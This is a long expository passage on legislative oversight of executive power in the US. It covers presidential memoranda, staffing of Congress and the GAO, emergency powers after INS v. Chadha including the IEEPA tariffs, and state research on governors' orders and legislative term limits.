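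Executive orders and proclamations, the more visible forms, made up 68% of these significant directives under unified government and 58% under divided government. The gap shrinks to about six percentage points after controlling for the president, the subject and the time in office. Unimportant directives, which presidents have little reason to hide, showed no consistent difference.

Kaufman and Rogowski then counted significant directives per year, using much the same controls as Bolton and Thrower. Executive orders were slightly less common under divided government, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Significant memoranda and similar documents were about 48% more common, and significant directives overall were about 25% more common. Presidents facing a hostile Congress therefore seem to have acted on their own more often and less visibly.

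This is a serious problem for the claim that a well-staffed Congress restrained presidents after 1945. It does not affect the finding for earlier years, which the newer data do not cover. Kaufman and Rogowski also did not measure congressional staff, so we cannot tell from their results whether presidents would have done even more against a weaker Congress. They acknowledge that their method does not support strong causal conclusions. Their classification of memoranda is also open to question, because it relies largely on how closely the wording resembles that of important executive orders.

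The publication rule of 1935 gave Congress information that did not depend on the president's goodwill, but over time presidents found ways to act outside it. Executive orders and proclamations made up more than 90% of significant directives before 1980 and have made up about 55% since. If presidents switch to memoranda to avoid scrutiny, they must think that scrutiny hinders them. But even a well-staffed Congress can miss the important directives if it watches only the documents it receives automatically.

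### More staff may mean more delegation

People who want Congress to have more staff often expect it to delegate less power as a result. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Saksa reported in Roll Call that conservative and liberal experts at a House hearing on how Congress could respond all called for more staff. The argument is that if agencies can no longer fill gaps in the law so freely, Congress will have to write more of the detail itself.

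There are good reasons to doubt that a more capable Congress would delegate less. Bolton and Thrower expect it to give less discretion only to presidents it opposes, and they concede in a footnote that it may give the executive more discretion overall, because it can monitor how the executive uses it. This makes sense, since delegating is less risky for a principal who can easily check the work. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, legislators who know as much as the agency still delegate because they cannot agree on how to respond to events, and more analysts would not resolve that disagreement.

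Whether Congress notices an agency misusing delegated power and can correct it is therefore a better test of its recovered capacity than how much power it delegates. Extra staff can do only so much to help Congress correct misuse. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, Congress has needed the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, to overturn what the executive has done.

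### Attempts at repair

The House has tried to rebuild its staff capacity. In 2019 it set up a Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, with equal numbers from each party. The committee made about 200 recommendations over four years. The House created a human resources office to help with hiring and a digital services team, and it separated the ceiling on staff pay from members' salaries, which Congress has frozen since 2009. For 2022 it raised members' office budgets by 21%.

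A subcommittee of the Committee on House Administration took over the work in 2023, and the committee keeps a list of which recommendations it considers finished. A recommendation can be listed as finished without any change having been made. One recommendation was to expand staff access to health insurance. The committee moved it from "needs attention" to "resolved" because members can choose between two kinds of plan for their staff. Members have had that choice since 2014, five years before the select committee existed.

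The extra money for members' offices coincided with some growth in their staff, from 6,329 in 2021 to 6,680 in 2023. Over the same period, House committee staff fell from 1,320 to 1,170. Committees do most of the oversight, while members' offices mostly help constituents, handle the press and follow legislation. Judged by staff numbers alone, the House added people in the wrong place for oversight, though higher pay may have persuaded experienced staff to stay, which a head count would not show.

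Committees can borrow staff more quickly than they can train them. The Congressional Research Service used to lend its experts to committees and no longer does, although the House Appropriations Committee has looked into reviving the practice. Committees still borrow people from executive agencies, much as they did before 1946. These people may know exactly where an agency's problems are, but they have a conflict of interest because they expect to return there, and they take their knowledge with them when they leave. They can help a committee understand the agency it oversees, but they are a poor substitute for independent investigators. Borrowing from the research service or GAO avoids the conflict of interest, but it only moves expertise around within Congress, and neither organization has many people to spare.

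### The fight over GAO

GAO is Congress's largest body of investigators. In 2025 it asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026, a 15% increase, partly to restore depleted staffing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff Adds, Fraud, Cyber Work*. House Republicans tried to cut its budget nearly in half, but they failed, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026), and GAO got $812 million, the same as the year before.

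GAO still lost staff, because pay, health insurance and prices went up and its budget did not. It went from 3,556 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 in 2026. Even if GAO receives the $860 million it has requested for 2027, an increase of 5.9%, Brown expects the number to fall to 3,210, about 10% lower than at the end of fiscal 2024. Congress never voted for a 10% cut in GAO's staff. Unlike the cuts of 1995, this loss is gradual, and it is happening after Congress rejected a more drastic cut. GAO told FedScoop in April 2026 that the changes in its workforce had had "a strong impact".

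The House Appropriations Committee tried again in May 2026, proposing a 25% cut to GAO's budget, but the Senate's draft bill of November would keep the full $860 million (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Saving money is unlikely to be the only motive. By GAO's own calculation, its work produced $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2025, about 77 times its appropriation, and GAO would still pay for itself even if that figure were far too high. The more obvious source of friction is impoundment. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the president's Office of Management and Budget replies that an arm of Congress has no authority over the executive. The House committee's bill would also have stopped GAO's head from suing under the 1974 impoundment law without specific permission from Congress, a restriction that the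 Senate draft does not include.

The parties also disagree over who should lead GAO. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and Gene Dodaro's ended in 2025. A 1980 law requires a commission of congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates, from whom the president may choose. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Republican leaders skipped the commission's deliberations in November 2026 and gave some Democratic offices until eight the next morning to suggest names. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee handles the nomination, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had sent separate lists last time too. Those earlier lists were sent only after the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates. The parties also failed to agree in the 1990s, and President Clinton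 chose a man who was on both their lists.

President Trump's choice to lead GAO is Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, which GAO has been arguing with over impoundment. A Senate committee approved him by December 1, and Republicans hope to confirm him before Democrats take power in the new Congress. One Republican senator, Thom Tillis, has kept him out of the group of nominees the Senate plans to confirm in a single vote, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*. If the Senate confirms Ueland, his term would run into the 2040s, and GAO could become less willing to challenge the White House even if it keeps all its auditors.

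## Emergency powers that Congress could not take back

In the 1970s Congress gave presidents wide emergency powers and kept a simple way to end any emergency. It lost that safeguard in a 1983 immigration case, but presidents kept the powers.

### What Congress granted and what it kept

A US president who declares a national emergency gains powers that many statutes reserve for emergencies. By the early 1970s Congress had lost track of these powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate formed a committee to study ending the only emergency it knew about, which President Truman had declared in 1950, and the committee discovered three more. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) traces the Senate's concern to 1970, when President Nixon justified paying for military action in Cambodia under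 a Civil War-era law called the Feed and Forage Act. It counts about 470 legal provisions tied to the four emergencies.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set rules for new ones. The House passed it with 388 votes in favour (accounts differ on whether 5 or 40 members voted against). Under the act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which requires a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. The power to cancel executive action without passing a law is called a legislative veto. To keep committees from stalling a resolution, the act gave them 15 days to report it and the full chamber three more days to vote.

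A year later, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) let presidents block or regulate many foreign transactions, including imports, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Congress could end these emergencies in the same way.

INS v. Chadha, the case that ended the legislative veto, concerned a man who had overstayed his student visa. Immigration officials decided to let him stay, and the House alone voted to overrule them, as immigration law then allowed. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which requires a vote in both chambers and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto. Concurrent resolutions did not meet this requirement either, so Congress had to rewrite dozens of procedures.

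In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency required a joint resolution, which the president can veto, instead of a concurrent resolution, which he cannot. The sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, argued that this made no practical difference, because if both chambers wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, they would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution. That was true after Chadha, when a concurrent resolution no longer had legal force. Under the original act, however, majorities in both chambers could have ended the emergency without the president's agreement.

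### The arithmetic of recall

If every member votes, these are the numbers needed:

| | House (435) | Senate (100) | President's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| To grant the power | 218 | 51 | Needed |
| To end an emergency, under the 1976 act | 218 | 51 | Not needed |
| To end an emergency since 1985, if the president agrees | 218 | 51 | Needed |
| To end an emergency since 1985, if he objects | 290 | 67 | Not needed |

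Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 72 more representatives and 16 more senators than it took to grant the power. To keep an emergency in force, a president needs the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators, and in recent decades his own party has nearly always had that many. Under the original act, he needed about half of one chamber. The Niskanen Center notes that Congress made the same change to its laws on war powers and arms exports.

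The same numbers apply to repealing or narrowing IEEPA itself. Presidents have good reason to sign laws that expand their power and veto laws that reduce it.

### Reviews that stopped in 1980

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, and again six months later, and both times reported that ending it was not warranted. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had co-chaired the committee that designed the National Emergencies Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or any of its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency between the second review, in November 1980, and 2005. The Iran emergency is still in force. By early 2025 the act had called for about 90 reviews of it, but only the two under Church are on record.

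Congress came to treat the six-monthly review as an opportunity to vote rather than a duty. The act sets no penalty for missing a review, and the emergency continues whether or not Congress holds one.

The 2005 case shows that the threat of a vote may sometimes be enough to end an emergency. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution against an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation 14 days later, just before Miller could have asked the House to take the resolution out of committee. Bush may have had other reasons, but if the resolution did influence him, a count of successful resolutions would miss its effect.

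### The votes since 2019

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. The table shows the main votes since 2019. The figures up to 2023 come from the Congressional Research Service. The 2025 figures come from Inside Trade and from *Murkowski Seeks to Reassert Congressional Power Over Foreign Trade and Tariffs*, published by Senator Murkowski's office. The 2026 figure comes from Legis1.

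| Emergency | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican border, February–March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; House 38 votes short of an override |
| Mexican border, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it; Senate 7 votes short of an override |
| Covid-19, March 2022 | No vote | 48–47 | Died in the House |
| Covid-19, November 2022 | No vote | 62–36 | Died in the House |
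| Covid-19, February–March 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | No vote | 51–48 | Blocked in the House |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 52–48 | Blocked in the House |
| Canada tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 50–46 | Blocked in the House |
| Global tariffs, October 2025 | No vote | 51–47 | Blocked in the House |
| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | 219–211 | Had passed similar resolutions in 2025 | Sent to the Senate |

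The border emergency is the clearest example of the power Congress lost through Chadha. President Trump declared the emergency to pay for a wall with money from the defence budget. Majorities in both chambers voted twice in one year to end it. Under the 1976 rules, the first vote would have ended it.

In July 2023 the House voted on ending five emergencies, declared between 2003 and 2012, that supported sanctions and similar measures concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. No resolution won more than 30 votes, so the veto was not the obstacle in these cases. An emergency may therefore last for 20 years because Congress is content to leave it in place.

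House majorities have also blocked votes in advance. Each chamber sets its own rules, so a simple majority can suspend the act's deadlines for votes. In 2021, a Democratic House suspended them for a resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency. Its sponsor, Paul Gosar, introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House then suspended the deadlines for every resolution on that emergency. In March 2025, Republicans blocked votes on the Canada emergency through language attached to a government funding bill, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Senate votes to block Trump administration's tariffs on Canada*.

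The Republican ban ended in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend it until August, but three Republicans joined all the Democrats to stop him. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) reports that one of the three, Thomas Massie, said he was defending the House's constitutional authority over taxes, and that Don Bacon, another of the three, gave a similar explanation. The next day the House passed a resolution to end the Canada emergency, with six Republicans voting for it, but the vote was 68 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

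### Tariffs under a 1977 law

The 2025 tariffs show that a power Congress has delegated can grow without a new vote. Since 1990, presidents have declared about 1.5 new emergencies a year under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), mostly without controversy, but no president had used it to impose a tariff until 2025. That year President Trump imposed duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods, citing drug trafficking. He then imposed duties of at least 10% on all trading partners, citing trade deficits. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. He based his legal authority on two words in the act, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart.

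In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not give the president a power to tax. In a passage that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the president's claim with laws that explicitly grant tariff powers and limit them. One such law limits a temporary surcharge to 15% and 150 days. Roberts wrote that under the president's reading of IEEPA, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain him.

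Gorsuch had pressed this point when the Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025. He said Congress can delegate power by a bare majority but needs a supermajority to take it back. He called the result "a one-way ratchet" that gradually but continually adds to the president's power. The solicitor general, John Sauer, replied that Congress had originally kept a legislative veto, and Gorsuch acknowledged that the Court had struck it down.

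Sauer's counterexample was the end of the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, which he described as one of the biggest IEEPA emergencies ever, but it was not an IEEPA emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, members first introduced resolutions to end IEEPA emergencies in June 2023, two months after the Covid-19 resolution became law. Congress also did not force the president to end the Covid-19 emergency. The Senate majority was large enough to override a veto, but the House was 55 votes short. President Biden had already announced that he would end the emergency a month later, so the vote at most moved the date forward.

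In his opinion, Gorsuch called Congress the principal and executive officials its agents. He reasoned that a private principal can dismiss an agent who oversteps, but the president can veto a bill that would take back a power Congress gave him, so courts should demand clear wording before they find that Congress granted an extraordinary power. Amar (2026) finds this argument compelling in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* and says he made a similar one in 1996, when a Democrat was president. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, writing that "Congress holds the cards" because it can attach conditions to the money a president needs or refuse to confirm his nominees.

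Dreeben and colleagues side with Kavanaugh and add that judges are badly placed to predict whether Congress could win back a particular power. Some of their examples are weaker than they look. In late 2025 Congress repealed its authorizations for the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, with more than two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. But the repeal was part of the annual defence bill, so the vote does not show how many members would have voted to override a veto of the repeal alone. The wars were also long over, so a president could give up those authorizations much more easily than a tariff power he was using.

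### Missing votes and missing will

Congress had enough staff to end these emergencies, since every resolution to do so has used the same single sentence, with the date and number of the proclamation filled in. Staff cuts do not explain why the reviews stopped, because they stopped 15 years before the cuts of 1995. A heavy workload does not explain it either, because the Iran emergency was the first under IEEPA. The best evidence in this case of a real gap in what Congress knew is the committee of the 1970s, which began by looking for one emergency and found four.

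Chadha does not explain the missing reviews. For more than two years after Church's last review, Congress could still end any emergency by simple majorities, and it seems never to have tried. After Chadha, committees could still meet to review emergencies without the president's approval. The lapse is fairly strong evidence that Congress lacked the will to review emergencies, even when it had the power to end them.

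Members may have wanted to avoid blame. When the House debated the bill in 1975, Representative Romano Mazzoli said that regular votes would place "the blame as well as the glory" on Congress. A member who never votes on an emergency can avoid both. House leaders of both parties have spared their members such votes, which fits the idea that a principal gains by not overseeing its agent. It also fits the simpler explanation that they wanted to protect their own party's president.

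The president's veto was decisive in 2019, when both chambers had majorities for ending the border emergency. Its effect is less clear for the emergency behind the Canada tariffs. Majorities in both chambers had voted against that emergency by February 2026, and under the 1976 rules they could have ended it by agreeing on one resolution. But senators who expected the House or the president to block them could vote against the tariffs without having to answer for the consequences. Some might have voted the other way if Congress had still had a legislative veto.

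### How the remedies have worked

An expiry date restrains a president only if he can't extend it himself. Kavanaugh counted IEEPA's one-year limit among the act's safeguards, but presidents have renewed the Iran emergency for more than four decades. Expiry dates also fail when Congress keeps funding programmes after their authorizations run out.

A stronger rule would end an emergency after a fixed time unless Congress voted to continue it. This is compatible with Chadha, because the law itself would set the expiry date and any extension would be an ordinary new law. The president would need the votes of 218 representatives and 51 senators to continue an emergency, instead of 146 representatives or 34 senators to block Congress from ending it. If members avoided the vote, the emergency would end. The six-monthly reviews had no such consequence, and Congress ignored them. Senator Murkowski's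 office promoted a bill in 2025 to limit tariffs imposed without congressional approval, but it would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to become law.

Some states have made this change for their governors' emergency powers. In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature passed a concurrent resolution to end the governor's Covid-19 emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled, much as in Chadha, that the resolution had to go to the governor. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that emergencies end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature can end them sooner without the governor's consent. The legislature ended the Covid-19 emergency within weeks.

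Michigan's legislature also bypassed its governor. After the state supreme court struck down a 1945 emergency law in October 2020, lawmakers repealed it in 2021 by adopting a citizens' petition, which the governor could not veto. These cases show that a legislature can recover emergency powers, but not whether the new limits lead to better decisions in the next disaster. Congress cannot easily copy them because there is no national citizens' petition of this kind, and a constitutional amendment normally begins with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

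Limits on funding have a better record because the money runs out if Congress does nothing. In 2011 President Obama signed a spending bill that restricted transfers of prisoners from Guantanamo Bay. He objected to the restriction, but a veto would have risked a government shutdown. In the 1980s Congress barred President Reagan's administration from using appropriated funds for military aid to the contras, rebels in Nicaragua, but White House staff then helped finance them by other means. Withholding money does not always work. In 2026 Democrats held up funding for the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days without winning the changes to immigration enforcement they had asked for. Tariffs are hard to limit this way because they bring in money and the president does not need Congress to fund them.

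The Supreme Court stopped the IEEPA tariffs about a year after the first were imposed. Congress had not stopped them by then. The suits worked as a fire alarm because small businesses and 12 states complained, and judges could act without waiting for Congress. In an earlier case, a duty to report to Congress helped the people who were suing. The commerce secretary had to explain to Congress in advance why he wanted a citizenship question in the census, and his explanation contradicted the administration's own records. According to Dreeben and colleagues, this strengthened the case against the question.

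A court can decide that Congress never granted a power, but it cannot withdraw one that Congress clearly granted. Kavanaugh listed five other laws under which presidents might impose most of the same tariffs, although some require an investigation first or limit the rates and duration. By the time of the ruling, the government had collected billions of dollars from importers, and the Court did not say how the government should repay them.

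## State legislatures with and without capacity

Congress is a single legislature, so researchers can only compare it with its own past, when much else was different too. The fifty states allow better comparisons. Kousser notes in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* that their legislatures have much in common because they all share power with an executive. But they differ widely in staff, pay and session length. Political scientists often combine these in an index on which Congress would score 1. Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms*, reports state scores from below 0.1 to 0.63.

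Some states also limit how long legislators may serve. The Mackinac Center (2022) counted fifteen, with limits ranging from eight years in Nebraska to 24 in Louisiana and Nevada, and North Dakota's voters added a sixteenth in November 2022. Some legislatures can suspend an agency's rules without the governor's consent, because Chadha, the ruling that ended the legislative veto in Congress, does not bind state constitutions. Researchers can follow one state as its legislature gains or loses one of these features, and compare it with other states to check for national trends.

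### Governors' orders

Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, asked whether governors issue more executive orders when the other party holds at least one chamber, to bypass the legislature, or fewer, for fear of retaliation. They collected more than 24,000 orders that governors issued between 1993 and 2013, then excluded ceremonial orders, pardons and routine administration, which left 15,762.

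Barber and colleagues expected the answer to depend on the legislature's ability to retaliate. A legislature can pass laws over the governor's veto, for example to deny money for carrying out an order, but this requires a veto-proof majority or parties close enough in ideology for some of the governor's allies to join in. It can also use powers that need no new law. They measured one of these, the power over agency rules, because governors' orders often lead agencies to write rules. A state scored 0 if its legislature could not review rules, 1 if it could review but not suspend them, and 2 if it could suspend them.

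Georgia's governors issue an average of 422 orders a year and Connecticut's 5, so raw totals are a poor basis for comparing states. Barber and colleagues instead compared each state with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all states in the same year. They also controlled for factors such as the governor's party and formal powers, election years, and the legislature's staff and pay.

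On its own, divided government made no measurable difference. The difference appeared once they took the legislature's position into account:

| Legislature's position | Orders per year under divided government, compared with unified |
|---|---|
| No veto-proof majority | 10% more |
| Veto-proof majority | About 4 fewer |
| Parties unusually far apart | About 2 more |
| Parties unusually close | About 2 fewer |
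| No power to review rules | 4.8 more |
| Power to suspend rules | About 3 fewer |

They describe the four fewer orders as a 51% drop, but their printed coefficients imply about 41%. For rule review, divided government changes the logarithm of the number of orders by 0.23 − 0.18R, where R is the score from 0 to 2. That means 26% more orders under divided government when the legislature has no review, 5% more when it has review alone and 12% fewer when it has the power to suspend rules. In further tests, any one of the three conditions (a veto-proof majority, close parties or power over rules) seemed to be enough to restrain governors.

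These results support the idea that a principal is weaker when it is hard to take back the authority it has delegated. Six states let a simple majority override the governor's veto, so their legislatures can take authority back as easily as they granted it. The other states require three-fifths or two-thirds, which makes it easier for a governor to block bills that would withdraw authority.

Comparing each state with itself accounts for the fact that Georgia always issues more orders than Connecticut, but it does not rule out that governors in states with strong rule review have some other lasting reason to be careful around a hostile legislature. Only 20 states changed their score on the review scale during the period, so much of the evidence still comes from differences between states. Barber and colleagues also concede that they could not observe the orders governors considered and dropped.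 They did not count other kinds of directive, such as the administrative orders that governors of Illinois and Alaska issue, so some governors may have switched forms, as presidents seem to have done with memoranda.

In the state study, staff numbers and legislators' pay had no detectable effect on the number of orders. The study did not test whether staff mattered more under divided government, so it does not contradict Bolton and Thrower's finding that a well-staffed Congress restrained presidents it opposed. In their later book, *Checks in the balance*, Bolton and Thrower treat capacity as a combination of resources and powers, and argue from federal and state evidence that executives bypass legislatures with little capacity.

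Whether a legislature is in session also matters. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, Thrower and Bolton found that governors facing a hostile legislature issue more orders between sessions, but only where the legislature has no control over special sessions.

### Term limits in California

A term limit removes experienced members on a date fixed in advance, regardless of how well they oversee agencies. In 1990 California's voters limited legislators to six years in the Assembly, the lower house, and eight in the Senate. Members who had served since before the vote had to leave the Assembly by 1996 and the Senate by 1998.

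In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) measured how much the legislature changed the governor's proposed spending in three areas, using two budgets from before term limits and two from after. The governor was a Democrat for the first and last budgets and a Republican for the middle two, so each earlier budget has a rough political match among the later ones.

| Share of spending changed | 1980–81 | 1987–88 | 1997–98 | 2000–01 |
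|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 21.2% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 17.9% |
| All three | 19.5% | 14.4% | 6.8% | 8.4% |

After the limits, the legislature changed about half as much overall as before, but the entire drop was in health care. It changed slightly more of the higher education budget and about twice as much of the business services budget. A general loss of experience should affect all three, so something particular to health care may explain much of the result.

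Kousser made the same kind of comparison in other states. Legislatures with term limits in Colorado, Maine and Oregon also changed less of the governor's budget, while those without limits in Illinois and New Mexico changed more. That counts against a national trend as the explanation, although the comparison covers only five states. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Kousser*, he reasons that members with little time left are less willing to hold out in negotiations, and that newcomers are worse at judging how long the governor will hold out.

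Later evidence is less clear. *Testing the Limit* (Butcher 2020) found no distinct difference in final budgets or vetoes between states with and without term limits. Governors did slightly better under term limits, but the formal rules of the budget process were a stronger predictor of their success. Butcher concludes that legislatures have largely adapted. This is compatible with the earlier finding if term limits did harm at first and legislatures then recovered, or if the harm was small compared with the ordinary differences between states.

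Cain and Kousser also counted the requests for information from agencies that California's legislature attaches to the budget. The annual number fell from 199 before the vote to 119 in the first six years after it, and stayed at about 121 once newcomers had taken over. Inexperience cannot have caused the initial fall, because the veterans were still in office. Cain and Kousser think members who knew they had to leave lost interest in the unglamorous work of checking on agencies. Another possible cause is that the same ballot measure cut the legislature's budget, and the office that compiles these requests lost at least a third of its staff.

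Their study of committees does point to inexperience. Assembly committees rejected 36% of the Assembly's own bills before the limits and 23% afterwards, when the committees were full of newcomers. In the Senate, where veterans were serving out their last years, the rejection rate for Senate bills fell only from 29% to 23%, a drop that could be due to chance. Screening a colleague's bill is different from overseeing an agency, but both depend on recognizing a bad proposal.

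### Michigan before and after

In 1992, Michigan voters adopted the strictest term limits in the country, which capped lifetime service at six years in the House and eight in the Senate. *Implementing Term Limits*, by Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson, draws on 460 interviews conducted over thirteen years, before and after the limits removed veteran legislators.

Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues (2010) report in *Legislators and Administrators* that monitoring agencies, already a low priority for Michigan's legislators, became an even lower one after term limits. Legislators also became more confused about how to do it. Butcher notes that some did not understand what monitoring involved until their final term. This is fairly direct evidence that turnover reduced the legislature's skill. But turnover doesn't fully explain the low priority, because members had little to gain from monitoring even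 when they could expect long careers.

Legislators also got their information from different sources after the limits. Local officials had been an important source before, and the interest groups that recruit candidates became a key one afterwards, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018). Legislators also relied on lobbyists, agency staff and the legislature's own staff. Michigan Public (2022) reported a broader claim by critics of the limits, that knowledge had moved to parties, bureaucrats and lobbyists. The council's account supports this more clearly for interest groups than for agencies.

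The council also concedes that nobody can isolate the effect of the limits. Over the same years, Michigan's income per person fell from above average to below average, which made governing harder. The council concludes that the limits mostly strengthened existing tendencies.

### Relying on agencies without questioning them

Newer studies disagree about whether term limits make legislators more dependent on agencies. Butcher and an assistant interviewed 101 legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Oklahoma, all of which have term limits. Of the 91 who gave a usable answer about monitoring agencies, 56 said they spent little or no time on it. About three quarters relied on agency staff for information at least somewhat. Newer members relied on agencies more than longer-serving members did, but monitored them no less. This suggests that incentives, more than lack of skill, keep monitoring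 low, though the interviews included no states without term limits for comparison.

In a 2016 survey of agency heads, Hardwick found that legislators in states with term limits asked agencies for information less often than legislators elsewhere. She had expected them to ask more often, to make up for their inexperience. With other factors held at their averages, the chance that legislators sought information from an agency head at least weekly was 5% in states with term limits and 12% in other states. Only 110 of the 793 agency heads gave complete answers, and 91 of those answered this question.

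Both could be right if legislators depend on agencies without asking them many questions. Several Oklahoma members told Butcher that agencies came to them. Hardwick also cites Kroeger's finding that agencies' requests account for a larger share of bills where legislatures have term limits or fewer resources. A legislator who hears mainly what an agency volunteers is in a worse position than one who asks it questions. Such reliance would be a clear case of dependence on the agent's own information, but the evidence so far only suggests it.

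Legislators may also compensate by writing stricter laws before they leave. *Term-limited legislators use lawmaking to keep a closer hold on policy implementation* (Vakilifathi, 2017) examined more than 6,500 sentences of state law on opening and closing charter schools, which are public schools with more freedom than most. After states adopted term limits, their legislatures added 21% more mandatory words to these laws. Vakilifathi argues that members who cannot stay to supervise a programme limit officials' discretion in advance. Strict wording achieves little, however, if nobody checks whether officials follow it. The study also covers only one subject, and many of the officials bound by these laws sit on local school boards, not in state agencies.

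### Whether permanent staff filled the gap

Staff can preserve knowledge that would otherwise leave with departing members, but California cut its expert staff just as it was about to lose its veteran legislators. The 1990 measure reduced the legislature's spending by 22%. Its supporters had promised to remove political aides, but legislators largely protected their personal staff and cut nonpartisan specialists instead. Three expert offices each lost at least a third of their positions, and one of them, the Assembly Office of Research, closed. The evidence of staff cuts is strong, but the cuts resulted from voters' distrust of their legislators and had nothing to do with growing trust in agencies.

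California's auditors are a more hopeful example. Legislators requested about 46 audits a year in the 1980s, 34 in 1991–96, and 43 in 1997–2001, when newcomers were replacing the veterans. The audits still covered fewer departments than before, 27 a year instead of 34. Even so, new members evidently don't need long experience to make use of permanent investigators.

Staff also helped uncover California's best-known scandal of the period. In 1999 a resident called a Senate committee's staff to ask who was paying for advertisements featuring the insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush. The money came from a foundation funded by insurance companies. His department's staff had recommended more than $3 billion in fines after a 1994 earthquake, but the department fined only one insurer, for $100,000. Newspaper reports and hearings followed, and Quackenbush resigned in July 2000. The Assembly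 had hired an outside lawyer with experience of white-collar crime, and several of the leading questioners were veteran legislators. The speaker had also created an oversight office, but it disappeared as the leadership changed after he reached his term limit in 2002.

Michigan's Auditor General does much of the state's oversight, according to the council's *Imagining What Should Be Robust Legislative Oversight in Michigan*. But the council's *Strengthening Michigan's Structure for Legislative Oversight* found that legislators often pay little attention to the reports they receive. It attributes this to strict term limits and the lack of any routine for agency heads to report on their successes and problems. Even when permanent staff preserve knowledge, oversight still depends on legislators acting on it.

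### Power over rules where staff are few

The power to suspend rules should be especially useful to a legislature with few staff, since a committee may be able to stop a rule without drafting a law or finding the votes to override a governor's veto. Barber and colleagues did not test whether it helps such legislatures more. Their result holds after controlling for staff numbers, so staffing alone doesn't seem to explain it. *Folk Theories and Constitutional Values*, a study of the states from 1970 to 2010, found that legislative vetoes were, if anything, associated with stronger accountability, contrary to the objection that they make it harder for voters to hold the executive responsible.

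In Michigan, a rule takes effect unless a joint committee blocks it within a set number of session days, so the agency benefits when legislators are inattentive. Michigan Public's *Michigan House passes bills to increase lawmakers' oversight of state departments* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the state House passed bills requiring both chambers to approve major rules, including those with a predicted economic effect of $1 million a year, before they take effect. The change would prevent a dangerous rule from taking effect because legislators missed it, but it would also add to the work of members who already do little monitoring, and they might begin to approve rules without studying them.

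### States that chose their own rules

States did not adopt term limits or legislative power over rules at random. States with term limits average 0.28 on the index of pay, staff and session length, and the others average 0.20. Limits were partly a reaction against career politicians, so voters tended to impose them on legislatures that already had more resources. Even without limits, those legislatures might have declined, or agencies might have gained power relative to them. Similarly, legislators who already watch agencies closely may be the ones who demand power over rules. If so, their vigilance, rather than the power itself, might restrain the governor.

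Choosing comparison states carefully reduces the problem. PoliSciData's *Term Limits Didn't Reduce Spending* describes a study that did this in two ways, one of which compared states with term limits to a weighted mix of states without them. The study found that term limits had little effect on state spending. Spending is easy to track in every state and year, but most evidence on monitoring comes from interviews and surveys that researchers did not repeat across the country.

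In 2022, Michigan voters replaced the old limits with a total of 12 years, all of which members may serve in one chamber, so representatives who would have had to leave after six years can now stay for twelve. If lost experience caused the decline in monitoring, monitoring should increase as they stay longer. If it does not, the decline is more likely due to how little legislators gain from monitoring.

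## The British Parliament and rules made by ministers

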